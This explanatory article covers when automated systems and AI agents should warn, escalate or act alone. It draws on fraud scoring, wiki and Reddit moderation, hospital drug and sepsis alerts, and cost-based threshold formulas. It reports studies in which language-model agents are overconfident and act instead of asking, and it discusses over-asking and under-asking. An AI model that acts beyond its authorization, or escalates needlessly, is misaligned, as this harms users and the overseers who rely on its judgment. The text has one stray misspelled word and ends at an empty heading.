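# When automated agents should warn, escalate, or act on their own

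## The three responses and the terms used to compare them

An automated system that finds a problem can tell someone about it, hand the decision to a person, or deal with it at once. Designers of fraud detectors, moderation bots and hospital alerts have had to choose among these responses for years. The choice now comes up for AI agents, AI models that use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or moving money.

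At three in the morning, someone buys a $900 camera from an online shop, using a card the shop has never seen and a delivery address in another country. The shop's fraud software rates the purchase as suspicious. It could let the payment through and message the owner, hold the payment until an employee approves or rejects the order, or decline the card immediately. The message may reach the owner after the camera has shipped. Holding the payment takes up an employee's time and keeps the customer waiting, perhaps until the office opens. Declining the card is instant, but the shop loses a sale if the buyer is an honest traveller.

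To *warn* is to inform a person without stopping anything or requiring a decision ("notify" and "alert" mean the same). To *escalate* is to pass the decision to a person, usually holding the action until that person answers. To *act alone* is to carry out or block an action without a person deciding first.

Engineers who build controls for AI agents also treat waiting as the core of escalation. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an escalated agent resumes work only after a higher authority responds. That authority can be another agent with wider permissions, so it is worth checking whether a system that "escalates" does so to a human. Designs differ in what triggers the pause. The five-plane design includes a separate engine that compares the agent's plan with a risk limit, whereas *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) defines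 escalation as a pause that the agent itself starts, for instance when its confidence in an answer is too low. An outside rule still works when the agent misjudges its own limits, though the agent's judgment may catch cases that no rule covers.

The *threshold* is the probability at which an agent switches from one response to the next. Where to set it depends on what mistakes cost. The *cost ratio* summarizes this as the cost of a wrong action divided by the cost of asking a person. If wrongly declining the camera buyer costs the shop $60 and an employee's check costs $5, the ratio is 12.

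Mistakes come in two kinds. A *false positive* is a harmless case that the system treats as harmful. For example, *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disputes among Reddit moderators, describes a keyword filter that removed a comment beginning "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot" because of the word "idiot". A *false negative* is a harmful case that the system treats as harmless, such as an approved payment on a stolen card.

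### Why most flags can be wrong

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful, whether or not a detector flags them. It is low for fraud and many other harms, which strongly affects how much anyone can trust a flag.

Suppose that 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that a detector catches 90% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent and the detector flags 90 of them. The other 99,900 are honest, and it flags 999 of those. That makes 1,089 flags, of which 90 are right: about 8%. This share, of flagged cases that really are harmful, is the detector's *precision*. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

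$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

Catching more fraud would barely raise precision. A detector that caught every fraudulent payment, with the same 1% false-positive rate, would still have a precision of only 9%, because honest payments far outnumber fraudulent ones. Cutting the original detector's false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 47%, as would using it unchanged on a riskier group of payments in which 1 in 100 was fraudulent.

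At 8% precision, the flags are still useful, because a flagged payment is about 80 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average one. But the low precision affects what the shop can sensibly do with them. Declining every flagged payment would turn away 999 honest customers to stop 90 thefts. Escalating them all, at five minutes each, would take about 90 hours of staff time. Warnings would be less of a burden, but whoever reads them would see eleven false alarms for every real one.

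*Alert fatigue* is the tendency of people who get many alerts, most of them unimportant, to stop paying attention to them. One sign is a high rate of *overrides*, which are decisions to proceed despite an alert, though an override can be correct when the alert is wrong. *Automation bias* is the opposite tendency, to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. Escalating to a reviewer who has this bias adds delay without adding much judgment.

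One solution is to treat flags differently depending on their scores. Many detectors produce a score, and the highest-scoring payments may be mostly fraudulent even when flagged payments as a whole are not. If the score is meant as a probability, its *calibration* matters, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the event occurs. Among payments that a well-calibrated detector rates at 30%, about 30 in 100 are fraudulent.

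### How working systems grade their responses

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, scores the risk of each payment from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, scores from 65 to 74 count as elevated risk by default, and scores of 75 or more count as high risk. By default, Stripe blocks high-risk payments and lets elevated-risk ones through, though on some plans it also queues those for the business to review. A score of 75 doesn't necessarily mean a 75% chance of fraud.

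"Review" is closer to a warning than to an escalation. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* explains that a payment marked for review continues to authorization, so it doesn't wait for the reviewer. A shop that wants to hold a purchase can require 3D Secure, which makes the buyer authenticate before the purchase can finish. This asks the buyer for evidence of identity instead of asking the shop's staff to judge the risk. Stripe cautions that indiscriminate use of 3D Secure may lower the share of purchases that customers complete.

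MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia and many other wikis, includes an edit filter that compares each edit with a set of rules. A matching rule can tag the edit so that other editors notice it, warn the person making it, disallow it, or block the account. By default, users who can write the other kinds of rules need an extra permission to write rules that block. Users typically set a new rule to only log its matches at first, then add stronger actions once the matches look right.

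The filter's warning doesn't quite fit the definition above, because it briefly stops the edit. ArchWiki's *MediaWiki:Abusefilter-warning*, the message shown on a wiki for users of the Arch Linux operating system, states that the software has identified the action as harmful, then adds that "you may submit it again to confirm it." It is still a warning in substance, because the user can continue immediately without waiting for anyone else to respond. A *hard stop*, by contrast, is an alert that blocks the user's action until someone else approves it.

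On Reddit, volunteer moderators run the communities, and many of them configure AutoModerator, a tool that matches posts and comments against patterns. It can report a post, which leaves it up and adds it to the moderators' queue; filter it, which hides it until a moderator approves it; or remove it. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators about that queue, and 106 of them used it, most commonly to review content that automatic filters had taken down. Several said they could see this content nowhere else, so the queue was their only chance to restore legitimate posts. One of the four who avoided the queue moderated two communities with millions of members each and left most of the work to AutoModerator and custom AI systems. Filtering is escalation only if someone reads the queue, because otherwise the post stays hidden as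 if it had been removed.

Reddit is changing how it detects rule violations but keeping much the same responses. Its new Rules Hub uses large language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a rule, and it will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work along with two other tools, The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reported in August. Moderators will still choose what happens when a post triggers a rule. Social Media Today quotes Reddit's description of the options as "send to queue, filter, or remove."

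### Levels of automation

Engineers ranked arrangements like these long before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers could share the remote operation of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten-level scale runs from a human doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the operator approves. A single scale cannot show that a system is highly automated in one respect and hardly at all in another, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. In the camera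 example, software gathers and analyses the data whichever response the shop prefers, and the responses differ only in who decides and who carries out the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues judged a design mainly by its effect on human performance, and secondarily by the machine's reliability and the consequences of errors.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs every action. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.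 *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the level as a setting in the software around the AI model. The people running the agent can adjust it for each task and each tool.

A level describes a standing arrangement, while warning, escalating and acting alone are responses to a single case. For example, an agent whose user is an "approver" may act alone on two hundred steps in an afternoon and escalate three.

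### Responding to a problem and asking permission

Discussions of how much freedom to give an AI agent often treat two questions as one. The first is how the agent should respond to a problem it has found, such as a stolen card, an abusive comment or a dangerous prescription. The second is whether the agent should ask before taking a risky step of its own, such as deleting a folder or issuing a refund. An agent usually asks through an *approval prompt*, a request that the user allow one specific action.

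The two differ in what happens when nobody replies. If nobody reads a warning about a stolen card, the theft goes ahead, but if nobody answers an agent's request to delete a folder, the folder stays and the task is late. Waiting is therefore usually safer for an agent's own steps, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

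They also differ in how people learn what the right answer was. A cardholder's dispute often reveals that a payment was fraudulent. But whether an agent should have asked depends on what its user had authorized and would have wanted, and reasonable people disagree about that. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI models ask before acting, sorts correct responses into four categories: act, ask for approval, request a missing fact, or refuse. Approval and missing facts need separate categories because a user's approval doesn't supply a missing fact, such as an account number.

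Three computer-science students with AI experience independently labelled all 156 of the test's scenarios. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 on whether the model should act at all and 0.44 on which of the four responses was right. That is moderate agreement at best, from three people of similar background, and the benchmark's designers treat the labels as a reference point, not as the truth. An agent can still make clear errors in either direction. *Over-asking* is escalating what the agent should have done itself, and *under-asking* is doing what it should have escalated. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* cautions that even pausing to ask can do harm, because pauses that are too frequent or too vague erode users' trust in the system.

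Sometimes both questions come up at once. Suppose an agent tidying a company's servers notices an employee's account copying thousands of files off them at night. The agent may have found a break-in, which is a problem in the world, but shutting down the account would be a risky, unrequested action of its own. Even if it is 95% sure of the break-in, it may still lack the authority to lock an employee out.

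A moderation bot is rarely in this position because it handles one kind of case. It can leave, hide or remove a comment. A similarly narrow hospital drug alert might compare a new prescription with the patient's other medicines. The designers of such systems know the possible actions in advance, can estimate base rates and precision from thousands of similar past cases, and can set thresholds for all future cases.

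Nobody can write out a comparable list for an agent with general tools. An agent told to clear out old customer records may search a database, write a script, email a colleague and delete files within a few minutes. A 1% chance of error might be fine for the search but unacceptable for the deletion. A sequence of actions that the agent has put together for the first time also has no obvious base rate.

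*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) offers one way to handle this, which it calls a delegation envelope: a set of actions that an organization has authorized by rule, so that people don't have to approve them one by one. Inside the envelope the agent acts. At the boundary it has to ask, and outside it the agent must escalate or hold back. Because the agent often has to infer from ordinary language whether an action falls inside, the paper also gives a version with probabilities. The agent may take an action *a* only if

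$$\Pr(a \text{ is authorized}) \ge \alpha(R(a))$$

where *R(a)* scores how severe the action is and the threshold *α* never falls as severity rises. Reading a file might need modest confidence, and wiring money a great deal. The probability here is the chance that the action is permitted, whereas a fraud detector estimates the chance that a case is harmful. An agent needs both estimates, because a user can authorize a step that does damage, and a harmless step can still be one that nobody allowed.

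## Setting the thresholds from costs and probabilities

Asking a person costs time whether or not the agent was right. Acting costs nothing extra if the agent is right, and possibly a great deal if it is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's intended action is right, *c* the cost of asking and *w* the cost of a wrong action. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*w*, so acting is cheaper than asking when

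$$(1-p)\,w < c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{w} = 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

where *R* is the cost ratio. A ratio of 4 gives a threshold of 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, use this rule to judge when language models should hand a decision to a person. They prove that any other threshold costs more on average, provided that the agent's probabilities are accurate.

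In the camera example the ratio was 12, so the shop's software should decline a payment without asking only if it is at least 92% sure of fraud. The threshold is 50% at a ratio of 2, 90% at a ratio of 10 and 99% at a ratio of 100. At a ratio of 1 or less the agent should never ask, because the question costs at least as much as the mistake.

### Earlier versions of the rule

C. K. Chow published a version of this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could "reject" a case instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates it for two classes. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the system should choose a class only when its probability exceeds 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the threshold is 80%. Estimates of 88% and 96% would then lead to the same choice, so the accuracy of the estimate matters most near the threshold.

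Horvitz applied the same reasoning to three options in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program, LookOut, read the email a user had open in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or fill in an appointment without asking. The expected value of each option is a straight line when plotted against that probability, and the best option is the one whose line is highest at the estimated probability. The thresholds are the points where the lines cross, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting.

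The threshold for acting rose when the user was concentrating on another task, because an unwanted calendar window would be more annoying. It fell when the user was in a hurry, because the user would lose more if the program failed to help. Users could enter their own values for each outcome or set the two thresholds directly, though Horvitz points out that a threshold set by hand still implies a judgment about how bad each outcome is. A manager who lets an agent act whenever it is 90% sure is implicitly treating a mistake as ten times as bad as a question.

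*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same rule to testing language models. It proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If *t* is 75%, a mistake loses 3 points. That is 4 points worse than a correct answer, while "I don't know" is 1 point worse, so the cost ratio is again 4.

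### When the estimate or the reviewer is wrong

If an agent always overestimates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points, a threshold of 75% makes it act whenever the true probability is above 65%, so its effective threshold is 65%. An agent that always underestimates by 10 points has an effective threshold of 85% and asks too often. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

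A small bias does little damage because it changes the decision only in cases near the threshold, where acting and asking cost about the same. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bias of *μ* adds an average of *Rμ*²/2 per case, in units of the cost of one question. Doubling the bias therefore quadruples the added cost. Overconfidence does more damage when the cost ratio *R* is high. At a ratio of 20, the threshold should be 95%, and an agent that is 10 points overconfident will act on cases where it is only 85% likely to be right. Acting on such a case costs three times as much, on average, as asking.

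Errors in estimated probabilities are rarely uniform. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Similarly, a shop whose fraud detector overestimates the risk of foreign cards could require a higher score before declining one.

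The basic formula also assumes that the person asked always answers correctly. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops this assumption for a small AI model that can pass its work to a larger one, and the same algebra applies to a human reviewer. If the reviewer is right with probability *q*, the threshold for acting becomes *q* − 1/*R*. With a cost ratio of 4 and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. This formula assumes the reviewer is equally reliable on every case. A case that confuses the agent may well confuse the reviewer too, which would make asking even less useful than the formula implies.

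### A worked example with four responses

A fraud system can also do nothing or send a warning, and the same method covers all four responses. In this example, which uses invented figures, *p* is now the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and a fraudulent payment that goes through costs the shop $400.

- Doing nothing costs 400*p* on average.
- A warning costs $1 to send and read, and prevents 30% of the harm, so its expected cost is 1 + 280*p*.
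- Escalation costs $8 of an employee's time. The employee never rejects an honest customer but misses one fraud in ten, so the expected cost is 8 + 40*p*.
- Blocking the payment stops all fraud but loses $40 whenever the customer is honest, so it costs 40(1 − *p*).

| Chance of fraud | Do nothing | Warn | Escalate | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **$0.40** | $1.28 | $8.04 | $39.96 |
| 2% | $8.00 | **$6.60** | $8.80 | $39.20 |
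| 8% | $32.00 | $23.40 | **$11.20** | $36.80 |
| 50% | $200.00 | $141.00 | $28.00 | **$20.00** |

Each threshold is the probability at which two neighbouring actions cost the same. Doing nothing and warning cost the same when 400*p* = 1 + 280*p*, which gives *p* = 1/120, or about 0.8%. The switch from warning to escalation comes at 7/240, or about 2.9%, and the switch from escalation to blocking comes at 32/80, or 40%.

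All of these thresholds are lower than most people would guess. A warning can be worth sending even when a payment is more than 99% likely to be honest, because it costs so little compared with a $400 loss. The threshold for blocking is only 40% because the employee reviewing payments misses one in ten frauds, at $400 each. If the employee caught every fraud, the two-response formula would be correct and the threshold would be 80%, since a wrongful block costs five times as much as a review.

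Now suppose the reviewers are overloaded and the fixed cost of a review rises from $8 to $24. Escalation is the best response only at probabilities between about 9.6% and 20%. Of the payments it used to review, the shop should now warn about those below this range and block those above it. A typical flag from the detector described earlier, which has a precision of 8%, now calls for a warning instead of a review. If the cost of a review passed about $30, escalation would not be the best choice at any probability.

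If the review cost returns to $8 and the warning prevents only 5% of the harm, perhaps because its readers seldom act on it, the warning's expected cost becomes 1 + 380*p*. The warning beats doing nothing only when *p* is above 5%, but escalation already does so above about 2.2%, so the warning is never the best response. It would have to prevent more than about 11% of the harm to be the best response at any value of *p*. A designer who wants to add a warning therefore needs to know how often people act on it, as well as what it costs to send.

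Some costs are matters of preference. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) presents a decision system for robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. It assigns a cost of 20 points to executing an unsafe instruction, 2 to asking about an unsafe one, 4 to refusing a clear one and 1 to asking about a clear one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot minimizes expected cost by executing when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19 (about 95%), refusing when that probability is below 2/5, and asking in between. If the only doubt is instead whether the robot has the tool it needs, the threshold for executing falls to 2/3. Derner describes the costs as stating a preference, not an estimate. Someone who thinks an injury is worse than 20 needless questions can raise the 20-point cost and recalculate the thresholds.

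Derner tested the system with three small language models on written instructions, without a physical robot. The system executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. On household tasks, its average cost was 0.28 points per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the three alternatives. One alternative was a prompt that told the model the costs and let it decide.

### What the simple rule omits

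Escalation takes time, and the harm from waiting depends on the case. Suppose each hour on hold costs the camera shop $2, and the office opens six hours after the order arrives. The fixed cost of escalation then rises from $8 to $20, so escalation is the best response only when the chance of fraud is between about 7.9% and 25%. The software should send a payment with a 30% chance of fraud to an employee at noon, but block it at three in the morning. Delay can do far more harm in medicine. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, associating each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality.

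*Irreversibility.* The rule compares acting now with asking now, but sometimes the agent can wait and learn more. Shaikh shows that waiting can be worthwhile even though an agent with accurate probabilities should expect its estimate, on average, to stay the same. New evidence might still change the decision, and an irreversible action rules that out. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that nobody needs a folder, and deleting a needed one would be eight times as bad as asking. The формula gives a threshold of 87.5%, so under the rule the agent should delete the folder. But it could move the folder to the trash for a month and see whether anyone complains, which is probably better than deleting it or asking now. Similarly, when LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

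*Limited reviewers.* The formula prices each question separately, whereas every question to a busy reviewer makes the others wait longer.

Considering each action separately can set the wrong threshold when errors are correlated. An agent might have to issue 10,000 refunds of $60 each, with a 1% chance of error on each one. Checking a refund costs $5 and the expected loss from not checking is only 60 cents, so when each refund is considered separately, the agent should act alone. If the errors are independent, about 100 refunds will be wrong. But if the 1% is the chance that the agent has misread the refund policy, there is a 99% chance that every refund is right and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but getting all 10,000 wrong might put the shop out of business. One $5 question about the policy would remove an expected loss of $6,000, but an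 agent that considers each refund separately will never ask it.

A wrongful block also harms the traveller, but the $40 counted only the shop's loss. If the shop adds $100 for the stranded traveller's trouble, the threshold for blocking rises from 40% to about 73%. Using the same threshold for every case can also spread errors unequally. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) examines systems that label text in many languages and pass doubtful cases to people. With one threshold for all languages, the system is more careful than necessary in languages with plenty of training data and makes too many mistakes in harder ones. A separate threshold for each language can hold errors to the same limit in all of them, but people then have to review a much larger share of the text in some languages than in others.

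### Checking the probability

Every formula so far assumes a well-calibrated probability. To check calibration, designers take past cases with known outcomes, group them by score, and compare each group's average score with how often the event occurred. If 200 payments scored around 30% and 20 of them were fraudulent, the detector overestimated the risk in that group by about 20 percentage points. The average gap across groups, weighted by group size, is called the expected calibration error.

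Designers can often correct such errors without changing the detector. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure for models that answer multiple-choice questions. The model states its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and a correction function, fitted on a separate set of questions, converts that number into a more realistic probability. If the probability meets a threshold, the model answers alone. Otherwise, it defers to a person. The designers then measure what share of the questions the model answers alone and how often those answers are wrong. A higher threshold usually reduces errors but leaves people with more questions to answer.

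Besides being well calibrated, a detector has to give harmful cases higher scores than harmless ones. If 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a detector that gives every payment a score of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish fraudulent payments from honest ones. The usual measure of how well a detector does this is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

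Scores can also be too coarse. One way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it the same question ten times and count the votes, but all ten answers often agree. When Derner used only the vote, the robot never executed a clear instruction under two of the six model configurations. If even a unanimous vote corresponds to a probability below the threshold, the robot can never act. Adding the model's graded ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk solved the problem.

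### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model in 2018 that scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63. At a cut-off score of 6, it raised alerts for 6,971 stays. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, a precision of 12%. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of the total.

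Many of the correct alerts gave doctors no new information because the patient was already getting antibiotics. Only 183 of the correct alerts, or one for every 38 stays with an alert, were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic had reported better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how each side defined sepsis and its onset. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside checks in which the model's AUC varied by location from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more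 cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. It performed better than the original at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. Precision at these cut-offs was only 13% to 26%. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model.

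Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits and stays at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, so that alerts couldn't influence the doctors' behaviour. They note that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 1.2% to 2.9% of cases, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. The definition that Epic had trained the model on gave the best calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, which is more than the base rate. In the fraud example, an error of that size near the bottom of the scale could lead the agent to escalate when it should do nothing.

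These hospitals could work around the problem by choosing a cut-off from their own data, based on how many cases it would catch and how many false alarms it would cause. They would need plenty of past cases with known outcomes, but the score wouldn't have to be a probability.

### The thresholds of language models

A language model that can ask for help has, in effect, a threshold for doing so, even if nobody chose it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models predicted recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

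To separate each model's threshold from its confidence, the two researchers gave each model a hint about how predictable the case was, such as that a lender approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. They then plotted how often the model escalated at each level of accuracy and fitted a straight line. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation. The last column below shows the cost ratio that would justify each threshold, calculated with the formula.

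| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 points higher than the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's was 38 points lower than the smaller GPT-5-nano's.

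The models had no information about costs in this part of the experiment, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But if a company upgraded from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini without changing any settings, its agent would go from treating an error as eleven times as bad as a question to treating it as twice as bad. The paper also reports that prompts and further training can bring a model's decisions closer to the formula.

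To measure the models' confidence, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints. If a model then escalated as often as it had with hints of 85% accuracy, they inferred that its estimate of its own accuracy was 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with a self-estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%, but only because its errors cancelled out. Its self-estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. Confidence was largely unrelated to caution. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, had the highest self-estimate but still escalated most of the time.

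The experiment is simpler than most agents' work, since every task had two possible answers, and the theory assumes fixed, known costs. The straight line is a rough summary, as some models escalated more at certain higher levels of accuracy than at lower ones. None of the eight is a current leading model, so the individual numbers are mainly evidence of how much models can differ. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found an even lower threshold in another model, Gemma 27B, which answered questions unless its confidence was below about 39%.

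### Overconfidence on longer tasks

Agents that carry out whole tasks tend to be overconfident too. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made after reviewing the finished work. Agents were best calibrated when told to look for bugs in the work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents built on GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five benchmarks tested, with expected calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66.

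More capable models may be less overconfident, though the evidence is mixed. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 points, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by 38 to 41 points. If those biases were the same at every confidence level, a model that predicted a 75% chance of success would actually have a chance of about 61% for GLM-5.2 and 35% for Qwen3.5-9B. But in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which coding tasks they could do, except within Anthropic's Claude family.

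Researchers disagree about whether bad decisions come mainly from bad estimates or from failing to use the estimates. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so many models accepted too much work and made little or no profit. A few, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned from failure, declined more contracts, and earned more.

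*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the opposite problem. As the penalty for a wrong answer rose, models kept answering even when their stated confidence implied they should abstain. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several experiments in which the wording of the option to abstain affected models more than the size of the penalty did.

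The two results may be compatible. The contracts always had the same stakes, so a model could do well with one fixed threshold, whereas the penalties in the other experiment varied, so the right threshold did too. If so, it makes sense to have the model supply only the probability and ordinary software compare it with a threshold calculated from the costs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tried this with the models' stated confidence and found significant gains over letting the models decide. Any overconfidence in the probability would still affect the decision, so the probability has to be calibrated before the comparison.

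## When a warning is enough

A warning prevents harm only if someone reads it in time and does something useful that they would not have done anyway. If half the readers change what they do, and the change prevents half the harm, the warning prevents a quarter of it. Much of the evidence on how often warnings prevent harm comes from hospitals, some of which have tested their alerts in randomized trials.

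### What override rates measure

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software can show an alert if the patient is allergic to the drug or takes another drug that interacts with it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of the alerts, depending on the study.

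An override can be the right decision. The doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble, or may plan to use blood tests to watch for side effects. Most of the research teams wrote criteria for judging whether overrides of each type of alert were appropriate, based on guidelines and earlier studies. Pharmacists or doctors then compared the prescriber's stated reason with the patient's chart. Reviewers who judged the same overrides agreed closely, with agreement scores of 0.79 to 0.97 out of 1.

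By this standard, between 29% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. The share was usually high for duplicate-drug alerts (82% to 98%) and ranged from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. The method is limited because a chart cannot show whether a doctor who typed "will monitor" had thought about the risk or just wanted to close the window.

At one hospital in the review, prescribers overrode 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged 84.5% of the overrides appropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, prescribers therefore overrode about 81 correctly and 15 wrongly, and accepted 4. If the 4 accepted alerts were also correct, most alerts were unnecessary, but prescribers still overrode about 15 of the 19 necessary ones. The override rate alone does not show how many necessary alerts were overridden.

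Wrongly overriding a warning can hurt patients. In one study of intensive care, reviewers found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Hindsight may explain part of that gap, if reviewers were quicker to call an override inappropriate when they could see an injury in the chart.

The timing of an alert also affects whether people act on it. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, had two pharmacy students watch staff on three heart wards in a London hospital. Prescribers overrode 80% of alerts during ward rounds and 51% at other times. The abstract gives an overall override rate of 69% for 199 alerts, but the detailed counts add up to 77 of 119, or 65%.

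The difference was largest for an alert that prompted staff to assess the patient's risk of blood clots. Staff overrode it 14 times out of 15 on ward rounds, but 6 times out of 19 otherwise. On a round, a senior doctor makes the decisions while a junior doctor types, and the group moves to the next patient before the junior doctor can fill in the form. Junior doctors usually did these assessments in the afternoon, and until then the alert reappeared for every drug they prescribed. One prescriber said they sometimes forgot to press the override button, and a colleague then had to ask why a patient's potassium had not been prescribed.

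### Kidney alerts that changed care but not outcomes

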